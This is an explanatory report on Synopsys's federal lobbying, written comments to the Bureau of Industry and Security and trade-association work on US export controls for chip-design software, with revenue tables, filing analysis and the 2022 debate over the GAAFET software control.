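# Synopsys's lobbying and public stance on US export controls

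## Synopsys's business in China and the export rules that affect it

Synopsys is an American company based in Sunnyvale, California. It sells software for designing and testing computer chips, along with ready-made pieces of chip design that customers build into their own products. China is one of its largest markets. Since 2019 the US government has increasingly restricted what American companies may sell to Chinese chip designers and manufacturers, and some restrictions apply specifically to chip-design software. Synopsys therefore has a financial interest in how Washington writes the rules. The public record of its dealings with these rules includes federal lobbying reports, written comments, the work of trade associations, and its executives' statements to investors.

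### Design software and reusable designs

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software for designing and checking chips and preparing them for manufacture. US export rules call part of it ECAD, electronic computer-aided design. The most complex chips contain more than a billion transistors, far too many to lay out by hand, so software does most of the design in stages. The US Bureau of Industry and Security described these stages in *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). An engineer first describes the circuit at the register transfer level, as signals moving between small storage elements. Synthesis software turns that description into logic gates. Other tools place the gates, route the wires between them, and test timing and power. The end product is a layout file, commonly in GDSII format, which a foundry (a factory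 that makes chips to other companies' designs) uses to produce the masks for printing the chip.

Synopsys's other main product is semiconductor intellectual property (IP), which consists of pre-designed circuits, such as a USB connection, a memory interface or a small processor, that customers buy to avoid the time and risk of designing their own. According to its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, Synopsys usually charges for IP per design, sometimes with royalties. EDA brought in 62.0 percent of revenue that year and IP 24.8 percent, according to the copy of the report at edgar.tools. Most of the rest came from Ansys, an engineering-simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025.

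Changing supplier is hard because each stage of the work passes its data to the next, so a new tool has to fit the ones on either side of it. The tools also have to work with a process design kit, the set of specifications that each foundry issues for its own transistors. An IP block proven on one manufacturing process gives less assurance on another. Because the technology changes quickly, the software needs constant upkeep, and Synopsys sends customers frequent updates. Most of its EDA licences let a customer's engineers use the software over a network.

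The lock-in has limits, though, since replacing one tool is much less work than replacing the whole chain. Synopsys supports industry-standard data formats that let tools from different vendors exchange designs, and some of its customers write their own tools. Synopsys wrote in its fiscal 2024 annual report that it and Siemens had an agreement to make their products work together and amended it when they settled a patent dispute in 2018.

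Synopsys's two big rivals are Cadence Design Systems, also Californian, and Siemens EDA, formerly the American company Mentor Graphics, which the German group Siemens acquired in 2017. The three together account for more than 70 percent of China's EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Smaller vendors specialise in one or a few stages of the design process. Switching from one of the big three to another gives a Chinese customer little protection from American policy, because Washington's May 2025 restrictions on design software applied to all three.

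### Revenue from China

Synopsys's fiscal year ends around 31 October, so fiscal 2025 ran from November 2024 to October 2025. The company assigns revenue to the country where the software "seats" or licences are located. Its China revenue would therefore include licences at a foreign chipmaker's design office in Shanghai but not those at a Chinese company's office in California.

| Fiscal year | China revenue ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) | China's share |
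|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No separate line in the annual report | 3,360.7 | – |
| 2020 | 420.8 | 3,685.3 | 11.4% |
| 2021 | About 563 | 4,204 | About 13.4% |
| 2022 | 795.4 (restated: 774.3) | 5,081.5 (restated: 4,615.7) | 15.7% (restated: 16.8%) |
| 2023 | 886.3 (restated: 855.0) | 5,842.6 (restated: 5,318.0) | 15.2% (restated: 16.1%) |
| 2024 | 989.5 | 6,127.4 | 16.1% |
| 2025 | 814.3 | 7,054.2 | 11.5% |

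Some of these numbers are less certain than others. In its fiscal 2019 annual report, Synopsys included China in "Asia Pacific and Other", which excluded Japan and Korea. That category brought in $709.4 million, or 21 percent of revenue, so China revenue could have been no higher. The 2020 figure comes from a financial supplement in which Synopsys also gave China revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2021. The 2021 estimate adds fourth-quarter revenue from a data site, opencapital.sh's *China — Total Revenue*, to those three quarters, and is compared here with the $4.204 billion total that Synopsys (2021) announced.

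There are two sets of figures for 2022 and 2023 because Synopsys later stopped counting Software Integrity, a business that tested computer code for security flaws. The larger figures are the original ones, from Synopsys' *Financial Supplement Q4 FY2023* (2023), and the restated ones are from the fiscal 2024 annual report. China's share is higher in the restated figures because Software Integrity sold little there. The annual report also confirms the 2024 figure that secondary sources give, $989.5 million, or about 16 percent.

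Synopsys's China revenue more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, a period in which Washington issued most of its new chip controls. It then fell by $175 million in fiscal 2025, according to the annual report's segment note in edgar.tools' *Segment Disclosure*. Quarterly figures at opencapital.sh show that about three quarters of the drop came in the six months to April, before the US government imposed new restrictions on Synopsys's exports to China in a letter of 29 May 2025. The letter therefore cannot account for a decline that was already well under way, though two timing differences exaggerate how much of the drop came early. Fiscal 2024 had an extra week in its first quarter, and Ansys, whose purchase closed on 17 July according to Synopsys (2025), added sales to the second half of fiscal 2025.

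Ansys also distorts the fall in China's share of revenue because it added to the total. It supplied 10.7 percent of the year's revenue. If none of that came from China, China's share of the rest of the company's revenue would be about 12.9 percent. This is the highest that share could have been, and it is still well below the previous year's 16.1 percent.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to everything in the United States, to American-origin products wherever they are, and to some foreign products that contain enough controlled American content or depend on American technology. Lawyers from Covington & Burling explained these rules at a June 2026 webinar held by the chip-design software industry's trade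 association, the ESD Alliance (2026).

An exporter first classifies the product. Items on BIS's control list have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), while items that the EAR cover but the list does not describe go into a residual class called EAR99. The ECCN determines which destinations need a licence. ECCN 3D006, for example, covers certain software for designing chips with gate-all-around field-effect transistors (GAAFETs), the structure used in the most advanced chips. BIS controls this software for national-security and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries, where the national-security entry for China means that 3D006 software needs a licence.

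The exporter must consider how the customer will use the product as well as its destination. Any ECAD software subject to the EAR needs a licence if the seller knows that someone will use it to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China, Macau or certain other countries.

The last factor is the customer's identity. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS often refuses. If a Chinese company wants a layout tool that falls under 3D006, the destination alone determines whether the sale needs a licence. For a more ordinary layout tool, the seller has to ask what chip the company is designing and where it will have the chip made. But if the company is on the Entity List, the ordinary tool needs a licence too, even for designing a simple chip.

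In December 2024 BIS confirmed that the keys which unlock software come under the same export controls as the software itself. EDA customers run their tools on licences, so a customer that already has the program installed may still depend on an American supplier for the next key. Synopsys also sells some of its EDA tools as a cloud service. The Covington lawyers told the ESD Alliance audience that offering software as an online service does not inherently involve an export, although downloading the software, or technology created with it, may need a licence.

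### The rules that touched design software

| Date | Action | What it meant for design software |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and phone maker, on the Entity List | Sales to Huawei need a licence |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, on the Entity List | Sales to SMIC need a licence |
| August 2022 | BIS publishes the GAAFET software rule | New ECCN 3D006, in force from 14 October 2022 |
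| October 2022 | BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Main targets are hardware and American support for certain Chinese factories |
| October 2023 | BIS expands the 2022 chip rules | More chips fall under control, and more countries need licences |
| December 2024 | BIS adds software controls | ECCNs 3D992 and 3D993 cover tools for packaging several chips together and for advanced chip-printing methods; keys come under the same controls as software |
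| 29 May 2025 | Synopsys receives a letter from BIS | New restrictions on its exports to China |
| 2 July 2025 | BIS withdraws the letter | The May restrictions end |

The Entity List was already affecting Synopsys by May 2020, when the company told investors that its financial targets assumed the existing Entity List restrictions would last for the rest of the fiscal year (Synopsys 2020). Its targets for fiscal 2024 assumed no further changes to the list or to export controls generally.

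The 2022 GAAFET rule restricted a type of software, whoever in China wanted to buy it, whereas a listing restricts sales to particular customers. The rule began with a December 2021 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. GAAFETs are transistors whose gate wraps all the way around the channel that carries the current, and they are key to chips at 3 nanometres and below. BIS justified the control by saying it expected these faster, more efficient chips to serve military as well as commercial purposes.

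Control 3D006 covers only tools "specially designed" for developing GAAFET chips, not every tool that can design one. The tool must also be specially designed either to carry a design from register transfer level to final layout or to optimise power or timing. BIS conceded in the rule that this test could be hard to apply to a particular program, and asked industry which features were particularly suited to GAAFET work. Respondents disputed the wording in their written comments.

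The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 affected EDA less directly, through their limits on advanced chips and the factories that make them. Together, the published rules still allowed a good deal of business. A Chinese company on no restricted list could generally keep buying ordinary tools to design ordinary chips. This probably helps explain why Synopsys's China revenue kept growing through fiscal 2024, but the revenue figures are not broken down by customer or product, so they cannot confirm this.

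### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that lobby the federal government with their own staff, and the outside firms they hire, to file quarterly reports. Each report lists the amount of money involved, the issues and bills lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names and certain government jobs they previously held.

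Reported lobbying amounts are approximate because filers round to the nearest $10,000, so a reported $50,000 could be anything from about $45,000 to $55,000. According to ProPublica, a news organisation that republishes the filings, outside firms need not disclose payments below $3,000 a quarter, and organisations with in-house lobbyists need not disclose quarterly spending below $13,000. The law adjusts both thresholds for inflation. ProPublica also warns that some organisations wrongly include other spending, such as the cost of lobbying state governments. A company's own total normally includes what it paid outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts that money twice.

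Each lobbying report gives one total for all the subjects it covers. One lobbying engagement on ProPublica's site covers tax, the Defense Department's chip supply, the CHIPS and Science Act, artificial intelligence and trade with China, so readers can't tell how much of the fee went to each. Its trade entry mentions "export controls - including amendments to Export Administration Regulations (EAR)". The entry omits whether the client wanted those amendments tightened, loosened or dropped, because the law does not require filers to state a position. Filers also don't have to name the officials their lobbyists met, give the dates of meetings or attach the papers the lobbyists handed over.

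## What Synopsys's federal lobbying reports show

Synopsys did little recorded federal lobbying before 2023. By April 2024 it had registered in-house lobbyists and had just hired two outside firms to lobby on issues that included export controls. The U.S. Senate publishes the filings under generic titles, with *Lobbying Registration* for the filing that opens an engagement and *Lobbying Report* for the quarterly filings that follow.

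### From research tax breaks to export controls

Synopsys became a client of Canyon Snow Consulting, a California firm, on 1 May 2009, according to a filing record from the U.S. Senate (2010). The firm registered to lobby on international corporate tax and tax incentives for research, as ProPublica's *Lobbying by Canyon Snow Consulting on behalf of Synopsys Inc* shows. LegiList's *Software development and sales*, an index of the firm's filings for Synopsys, lists a "no activity" report for every quarter from July 2009 to the end of 2010.

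A later engagement concerned the Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department programme that helps turn laboratory chip research into working prototypes. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Synopsys, Inc* names six lobbyists, among them Daniel Sennott, a former minority staff director of the House Armed Services Committee. They filed reports for four consecutive quarters, beginning with a fourth quarter, and then ended the engagement. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, funded the programme, so the lobbying probably started no earlier than the fourth quarter of that year.

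In March 2023 Synopsys hired S-3 Group, a Washington consultancy whose team included former aides to the Republican whip Steve Scalise and the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) for this engagement lists the importance of design software to American competitiveness, research, the CHIPS Act and the tax deduction for research spending. The bills listed on ProPublica's page for the engagement deal only with research tax and the annual defence authorisation.

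None of these registrations mentions export controls, and none covers the years when BIS put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, wrote the GAAFET software rule and issued the October 2022 chip rules. Synopsys may still have pressed its views in that period through trade associations or through written comments on proposed rules, which the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not treat as lobbying contacts.

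Synopsys registered its own staff as lobbyists effective 7 July 2023, according to the U.S. Senate's client record. Export controls appear in the next quarterly report and in every later in-house report described here.

Two more firms joined on 1 April 2024. One of them, the large law and lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, assigned ten people to the account. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists their subjects as the coming tax debate, export controls, outbound investment (American investment in foreign companies, here mainly Chinese ones) and "monitoring" of defence bills, appropriations and the "China Committee", presumably the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Because part of the work was monitoring rather than advocacy, the firm may have spent much of its time reporting back to Synopsys.

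U.S. Senate records show the same start date for H&M Strategies, a smaller consultancy. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements* lists the firm's subjects as research tax, export controls and US-China trade. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which the firm signed that July, lists two bills under trade, H.R. 6349 and H.R. 7151, and contacts only with the House and Senate. Synopsys's own staff dealt with federal agencies as well as Congress.

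### How the trade entries grew

The table compares what Synopsys's in-house lobbyists reported under trade. It skips some quarters, so an item may have first appeared slightly earlier than the table shows.

| Quarter | Export-control and investment matters | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | Amendments to the EAR, including the October 7 rules; separately, US-China relations, export controls and outbound investment | Congress, National Security Council, Commerce Department, BIS, Treasury, International Trade Administration |
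| Q4 2024 | Remote Access Security Act; Export Control Reform Act; amendments to the EAR; Outbound Investment Transparency Act | Congress, National Security Council, Commerce, Treasury, State Department |
| Q2 2025 | Chip Security Act and FIGHT China Act added | Congress, National Security Council, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS |
| Q3 2025 | Tariffs and the 2026 defence bills added | Trade Representative, Treasury and White House Office added |
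| Q4 2025 | STRIDE Act and AI OVERWATCH Act added | No change |
| Q1 2026 | MATCH Act, Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, Interagency Coordination in Export Controls Act, BIS IT Modernization Act and H.R. 5853 added | White House Office dropped |
| Q2 2026 | 2027 defence bills added; STRIDE, AI OVERWATCH, Full AI Stack and Interagency Coordination Acts dropped | Office of Science and Technology Policy dropped |

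The "October 7" rules are the chip controls BIS issued on that date in 2022. Synopsys listed their "impact" in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2023) for July to September, just before BIS expanded the rules in October 2023. The timing is consistent with an attempt to influence the revision, but the same entry refers to "implementation" of trade rules, so Synopsys could equally have been asking officials how to comply with the existing ones.

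By the last quarter of 2024, Synopsys was naming particular bills. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for that quarter lists one on export controls, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the use of American technology over a network from abroad. The bill bears directly on Synopsys's cloud service for chip design, which the existing rules do not automatically treat as an export. All the later reports in the table list the bill or its successor in the next Congress.

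The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter of 2025 adds the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include a way to check their location so that exporters and BIS could detect smuggling. Synopsys's customers make those chips, not Synopsys itself. The requirement could raise those customers' costs or bring Synopsys extra sales of tools and ready-made circuits for the new feature, so even the company's commercial interest in the bill is unclear.

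In the same report, Synopsys first listed the FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, artificial intelligence and some other technologies. Congress later put outbound-investment provisions into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, and Synopsys then cited that law instead of the FIGHT China Act.

In the April to June 2025 quarter, BIS also sent Synopsys the letter restricting its exports to China. Synopsys reported contacts with BIS and the two White House councils on security and economics, but those contacts could have come before the letter, after it or both. Synopsys did not mention the letter in the trade entry. It had already used the phrase "amendments to" the EAR in 2023, so its use of the phrase in this quarter does not indicate a response to the letter.

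The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter added tariffs to the subjects Synopsys lobbied on and named three more executive bodies, including the Trade Representative's office, which handles trade negotiations and some tariffs. Synopsys listed tariffs and export controls in one entry, so the three bodies may have been added more because of tariffs than export controls.

Synopsys added the AI OVERWATCH Act, among other items, to its list in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025. The act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can review arms sales. The list is longest in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the following quarter. Additions that quarter included the MATCH Act, which would bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones, and the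 Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, which, judging by its title, aims to increase exports. Synopsys shortened the list in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 but kept the Remote Access Security, Chip Security and MATCH Acts.

The list of bills grew partly because Congress introduced new ones. Synopsys could not have named the Chip Security Act in 2023, for example, because nobody had introduced it yet. A longer list is therefore weak evidence of more intensive lobbying, since Synopsys could have held one meeting on each bill or twenty. The steady presence of the Remote Access Security Act is better evidence of a lasting interest, because the bill affects a service that Synopsys sells.

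Synopsys sells to China and may well have opposed some of the bills that would restrict sales there, but its lobbying reports don't show whether it did. Companies with opposing views on export controls file very similar entries. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the AI company Anthropic lobbied on export controls at BIS and the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied on "export control reform". Anthropic had publicly argued for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia's chief executive had called the controls a failure. Axios also reported that the chipmaker AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act, which Synopsys named in the same quarter, but this doesn't show that the two companies took the same side.

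Synopsys often added "all provisions" after a bill's name. The phrase indicates how much of the bill the lobbying covered, and a company could use it whether it wanted to pass the bill, defeat it or change a definition. A software supplier might realistically seek a narrower definition. For example, it could accept a control on remote use of AI chips while asking Congress to leave out design software. The filings contain no evidence that Synopsys asked for this.

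### The people who did the lobbying

Dustin Todd signed all the in-house reports in the table. He is Synopsys's head of worldwide government affairs and previously led government affairs at Amazon and at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main American chip-industry association, according to Synopsys's *Dustin Todd*. He has also been chief of staff to Paul Tonko, a Democratic congressman from New York. SIA has itself lobbied on chip export controls. Todd's department must approve in advance any advocacy Synopsys conducts through a trade association, under the policy in Synopsys's *Government Affairs*.

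The first colleague listed with Todd on the reports was Stewart Barber, who had worked in the Trade Representative's office from July 2017 to February 2019 and then at the White House until January 2021. He worked at the White House when BIS put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, but his job titles do not show whether he had any part in those decisions.

The reports listed Andrew Rollo alongside Barber by the end of 2024 and continued to list him after Barber's name disappeared. Rollo was an economist for the Senate Finance Committee before moving to the White House in November 2017. He worked there on international trade and investment for the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, first as a director and then as a senior director, until January 2020. He was at the Export-Import Bank, the government's export-finance agency, from January 2021 to July 2024, and was lobbying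 for Synopsys within six months of leaving.

These careers suggest that Synopsys wanted people who knew how the White House and Congress make trade policy. In 2025 its lobbyists contacted both councils where Rollo had worked. The filings do not link individual lobbyists to individual meetings, so they cannot show that he made those contacts or that his background helped Synopsys get access.

Synopsys lists Natalie Kamphaus with Todd and Rollo in its trade entries from the second quarter of 2025 onwards. Garth Spencer, a former Senate committee aide, joined them for the last two quarters of that year. In 2026 Synopsys also listed Stephanie Eftimiades, but only for subjects such as defence, space and appropriations. These had become a larger part of its lobbying after it bought Ansys.

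### Spending and the Ansys trap

An annual total for Synopsys should use the spending figures in its in-house reports, without adding the fees of S-3 Group, Brownstein and H&M Strategies. That total would also include lobbying on many issues other than export controls. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, Synopsys reported lobbying on seven subjects. Export controls appeared only in the trade entry, which also covered tariffs and outbound investment.

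A search for Synopsys by name can also return another company's spending. The law firm DLA Piper reported $80,000 in income for the first quarter of 2025 from a client called "Synopsys, Inc.", according to the U.S. Senate (2025). The record lists the client as an engineering simulation software company in Pennsylvania, with a start date in September 2021. DLA Piper lobbied only on defence appropriations for "advanced engineering simulation". These details match Ansys, a Pennsylvania company that Synopsys acquired on 17 July 2025. Most likely, someone changed the client's name in the database after the purchase, and the new name then appeared on older filings. The $80,000 belongs in Ansys's lobbying total for that quarter, and none of it was spent on export controls.

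Quiver Quantitative's *Lobbying Update* on Ansys reports that the company spent $130,000 in the second quarter of 2025 on lobbying about "the value of engineering simulation software and government appropriations". Synopsys used the same words in its own third-quarter report, where it also added Ansys as an affiliated organisation. It evidently took over Ansys's lobbying agenda when it acquired the company. Any rise in Synopsys's spending from July 2025 may therefore come from lobbying on simulation software, even though it would follow soon after the dispute over exports to China.

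The spending figures for Synopsys's rival Cadence are too incomplete to rank the companies. Quiver Quantitative's *Lobbying Update* on Cadence covers only one filing for the third quarter of 2025, and Cadence may have made others that quarter. The filing reported $20,000 for lobbying on defence bills and digital engineering tools for combat systems. Like Synopsys, Cadence has looked for lobbyists with experience in trade policy. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Cadence Design Systems, Inc* shows that it hired Clete Willems, a former White House and Trade Representative official, and Brian Pomper, a former chief international trade counsel at the Senate Finance Committee.

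### The political action committee

In July 2024, Synopsys set up a political action committee, a fund that gives money to election campaigns. Certain employees can contribute voluntarily, and Synopsys says the fund supports candidates for Congress who share the company's "legislative priorities and policy positions". The company pays the administrative costs but puts none of its own money into the fund.

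By the end of 2024 the committee had received $56,000 and spent $5,000, leaving $51,000, according to ProPublica's *Synopsys, Inc. Political Action Committee Synopsys Pac*. It spent $2,500 by the end of September and another $2,500 after the November election. The total equals the most that an established committee of this kind may give a single candidate for one election. Todd was the committee's treasurer and was still listed in that post on a July 2025 Federal Election Commission registration form (FEC, 2025).

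## Written comments to regulators and work through trade associations

Unlike its lobbying reports, Synopsys's written comments to BIS state what the company wanted. The clearest comments are from September 2022, when BIS was taking comments on ECCN 3D006, its new control on software for designing GAAFET chips. Synopsys filed one comment alone and another with Cadence and Siemens. A coalition of semiconductor companies, the Ad Hoc Working Group on Item 3D6, also commented, and may or may not have included Synopsys.

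### The 2022 comments

In its own filing, Synopsys asked BIS to "publish a clarification" that design software could be "released" from the control under paragraphs (b)(3) and (b)(4) of the EAR's definition of "specially designed", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control*. It also wanted the software to qualify for a licence exception called TSR.

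In a more guarded joint comment, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked how the definition applied to tools also used to design chips without GAAFETs, and to tools that are not. They called this a "binary and threshold question" and said the answer would help exporters classify their products and decide when to ask BIS for a formal ruling. In the passages Export Compliance Daily quoted, the three companies did not press for a particular answer, although Synopsys did in its own comment.

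The working group formed after the Wassenaar Arrangement added the software to its control list. In a nine-page comment, the group requested the same release and licence exception and suggested alternative wording for the rule. The comment referred to the customers of "the three leading EDA software companies", but Export Compliance Daily did not list the group's members. The group's other arguments, including one about software piracy, therefore can't be attributed to Synopsys.

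Synopsys may have told BIS more than its public comments contain. BIS asked which features make a tool particularly suited to GAAFET work, and the rule in the Federal Register (2022) let commenters submit a confidential version alongside the public one. A detailed public answer would have described Synopsys's products to its rivals, so the company had good reason to submit a confidential version.

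### What "specially designed" covers

The EAR's definition has two steps. The first covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions that a control describes, as well as software for use in or with a controlled product. The second excludes some of these items.

Paragraph (b)(3) releases software that has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as software used in or with an ordinary product already in production. An "ordinary" product here is either off the control list or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest level of control. Paragraph (b)(4) releases software that the developer knew would be for use with both controlled and ordinary products, if documents from the time of development prove it.

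If a company sells a layout tool for chips with FinFETs, the generation of transistors before GAAFETs, and then adds routines for GAAFET designs, those routines could bring the new version within the first step. If they give the tool new capabilities, (b)(3) probably won't release it. But (b)(4) still could, if the company can show from its development records that it always meant the tool for both kinds of chip, and if the FinFET chips count as ordinary products. An add-on that works only for GAAFET designs would fail both tests and stay controlled.

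This reading would greatly narrow the control, because suppliers seldom build a whole design tool for one type of transistor. Larry Disenhof, who worked on export compliance at Cadence, made this point at an industry webinar before the rule existed. He said most EDA software was "node-agnostic", meaning that it works across generations of chips (McLellan, 2021, *ESD Alliance Webinar on Export Control with Cadence's Larry Disenhof*). He warned against accidentally controlling tools that could handle the newest designs but had not been specially designed for them. The working group went further in 2022, writing that customers might need licences "when and if such 'specially designed' software is identified", which implies that it doubted whether any existing product met the test.

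The narrow reading is defensible. A control on every tool capable of GAAFET work would catch mainstream products that companies also use for ordinary chips, and it would apply in many countries besides China. But a tool that can lay out a GAAFET chip is just as useful to a Chinese military supplier even if it can also lay out older ones. If BIS wanted to deny China that capability, leaving every dual-purpose tool uncontrolled would defeat much of the purpose.

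The companies also asked for clarification because the release paragraphs fit physical parts better than design tools. A bolt is plainly used in an aircraft, but an engineer uses a layout tool to create a chip, and it is debatable whether that counts as use "in or with" the chip. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, also sought clarification, noting that the EU had no standard definition of "specially designed". A tool could therefore be controlled in one country but not in another under the same Wassenaar wording.

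### License Exception TSR

The TSR ("technology and software under restriction") licence exception lets companies export eligible software without an individual licence if national-security controls are the only reason one is required. The customer must first promise in writing not to pass the software on to certain countries. The exception covers destinations in the EAR's Country Group B, a long list that includes Taiwan, Israel and Malaysia but not China.

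TSR would therefore have made 3D006 software easier to sell outside China, including to companies whose engineers share tools across several countries, but it would not have opened the Chinese market. Synopsys argued that users of the software "have global operations" and that the exception was enough to protect national security. The working group estimated that the three big suppliers sell to 5,000 to 10,000 companies worldwide, many of which could one day need licences.

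The Federal Register rule listed TSR as unavailable for 3D006. It mentioned another exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, as a possible route, but that exception covers fewer countries and requires more paperwork. Malaysia, for example, is eligible for TSR but not for Strategic Trade Authorization.

BIS kept the control, and lawyers speaking to the ESD Alliance in June 2026 still described 3D006 as covering "specially designed" GAAFET software. It is unclear whether BIS accepted Synopsys's reading or granted its request for TSR. BIS could have settled the status of individual products through classification rulings without publishing a general answer.

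### The ESD Alliance and SEMI

The ESD Alliance does much of its work on export controls through an Export Committee. According to the alliance's *Understanding Export Regulations Affecting the Electronic System Design Ecosystem* (2021), the committee represents the industry before government agencies in Washington. Its stated goal is to teach the agencies about the industry's products and how the control list classifies them, so that "the correct level of export controls are applied". The committee also explains the rules to member companies.

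Disenhof chaired the committee in 2021. At that year's webinar he said that chip-design tools belonged in ECCN 3D991, a class controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and that EDA had faced only light controls for 30 years. The text of 3D991 didn't mention design software, however, so an engineer reading it might conclude that the class didn't apply. According to McLellan, someone had asked the Commerce Department to name EDA there explicitly. This would have put the favourable treatment in writing.

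The concerns included staffing as well as sales. Under American rules, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology or source code can count as an export to that person's country, even if the employee wrote the code. Moving design software into a stricter class could therefore require licences for some of a company's own engineers.

Cadence has been much more visible than Synopsys in this work. Disenhof had represented the industry to export agencies for more than 20 years, according to *Understanding Export Regulations with Larry Disenhof* (Smith, 2021). In April 2023 Cadence hosted an Export Committee seminar at its San Jose headquarters. The ESD Alliance's *The Impact of New Regulations on the Semiconductor Design Ecosystem* (2023) named two Cadence lawyers, Ada Loo and William Duffy, as the speakers. Loo was also on the panel at the June 2026 webinar, with outside lawyers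 and SEMI staff. None of these events had an announced speaker from Synopsys. Synopsys could still have worked on the committee or helped govern the Alliance, but the events give no evidence that it did.

The ESD Alliance is part of SEMI, whose members come from across the chip supply chain, including makers of manufacturing equipment and materials. SEMI has its own trade and export-control committee, which meets monthly to coordinate positions. In March 2026, SEMI brought 85 industry representatives to Washington, where they met with 120 congressional offices and with officials from BIS, the White House science office and the Trade Representative's office. One of their priorities was more transparent export licensing.

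In November 2020, when BIS was considering controls on "foundational" technologies, SEMI argued in *Bureau of Industry and Security* that most technology for chips, manufacturing equipment, materials and design software was not essential to national security. It added that much of this technology was widely available abroad, so US controls alone would probably fail to stop its spread. Design software was one item in a list, and SEMI focused mainly on equipment and materials. SEMI's position indicates what its members could agree on, but Synopsys may have wanted something narrower or had different priorities.

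### The Semiconductor Industry Association

SIA's comments need the same caution. The association says its members account for more than 99 percent of the American semiconductor industry by revenue. Neither that figure nor Dustin Todd's earlier job at SIA establishes whether Synopsys, a software supplier, was a member or sat on its board.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's main request, that the United States impose controls together with other supplier countries, barely changed between 2019 and 2025. In January 2019 it asked BIS to delay new controls on emerging technologies until they could be multilateral (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2019). It also asked BIS to drop any US control that the relevant international group had not adopted after three years, unless BIS could show a compelling reason to keep it.

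After BIS issued the October 2022 chip rules, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) repeated the call for allied action and asked BIS to publish major rules as proposals before putting them into force. If allies did not adopt similar controls, it wanted BIS to license civilian sales where Chinese customers could buy comparable products elsewhere. In April 2025 the association told BIS to "rethink" a "flawed" rule on exports of AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). That October the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) commented on a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and its first recommendation was again to avoid unilateral controls.

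These comments only occasionally mention design software. The 2019 filing doesn't mention it, but came closest to Synopsys's later argument. It asked BIS never to control technology for being "capable for use with" something sensitive, because almost any chip could meet that description. Synopsys's 2022 request relied on a similar distinction between what a product can do and what its developer made it for.

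One of the October 2022 restrictions covered products used to develop or produce chips "at" certain Chinese factories. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether it also applied to software sold to a separate design company whose work would later go to such a factory. The association thought the wording suggested that it did not. Many buyers of EDA software own no factory, so a broader reading would have required suppliers to investigate where each customer planned to have its chips made.

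In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked BIS to treat competitors evenly by fast-tracking licences for rivals' comparable products whenever it licensed one company's product. This would matter to Synopsys, because a Chinese customer that could get a licensed tool only from Cadence might build its whole design process around it. In the same filing, the association cautioned against building mechanisms into chips that might let the US government monitor their use. Synopsys later lobbied on the Chip Security Act, which raises a similar issue, but the association's caution does not show which side Synopsys took.

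By November 2024 BIS had put controls on GAAFET manufacturing technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) responded mostly with questions about reporting, employees and transfers between corporate affiliates. Its main software question was whether ECCN 3D907, which covers programs that reconstruct a chip's layout from microscope images, also covers programs that recover only part of the layout. The filing did not return to 3D006, which was not among the new controls.

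In 2019 the Semiconductor Industry Association recommended that BIS deal with some threats by telling individual companies that they needed a licence, instead of restricting a whole technology. BIS sent letters to individual companies in May 2025, but with very broad effect. Cadence's letter required licences for software and technology in the low-control classes 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), so keeping EDA in a lightly controlled class had not protected it.

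### Do controls send customers to Chinese suppliers?

The trade associations' case against unilateral controls depends partly on how Chinese customers would respond. In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that if controls cover only the most advanced products, the market left to local competitors may be too small to justify the cost of catching up. Broad controls, it said, would also give those competitors the market for ordinary products, and the revenue would help them improve. On this reasoning, restricting everything classified under 3D991 would do far more to build up Chinese EDA companies than controlling GAAFET tools alone.

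Reinsch and Junusova (2025) make a similar argument about EDA in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. They contend that current rules push China to develop its own design tools and services and so undermine American technological leadership.

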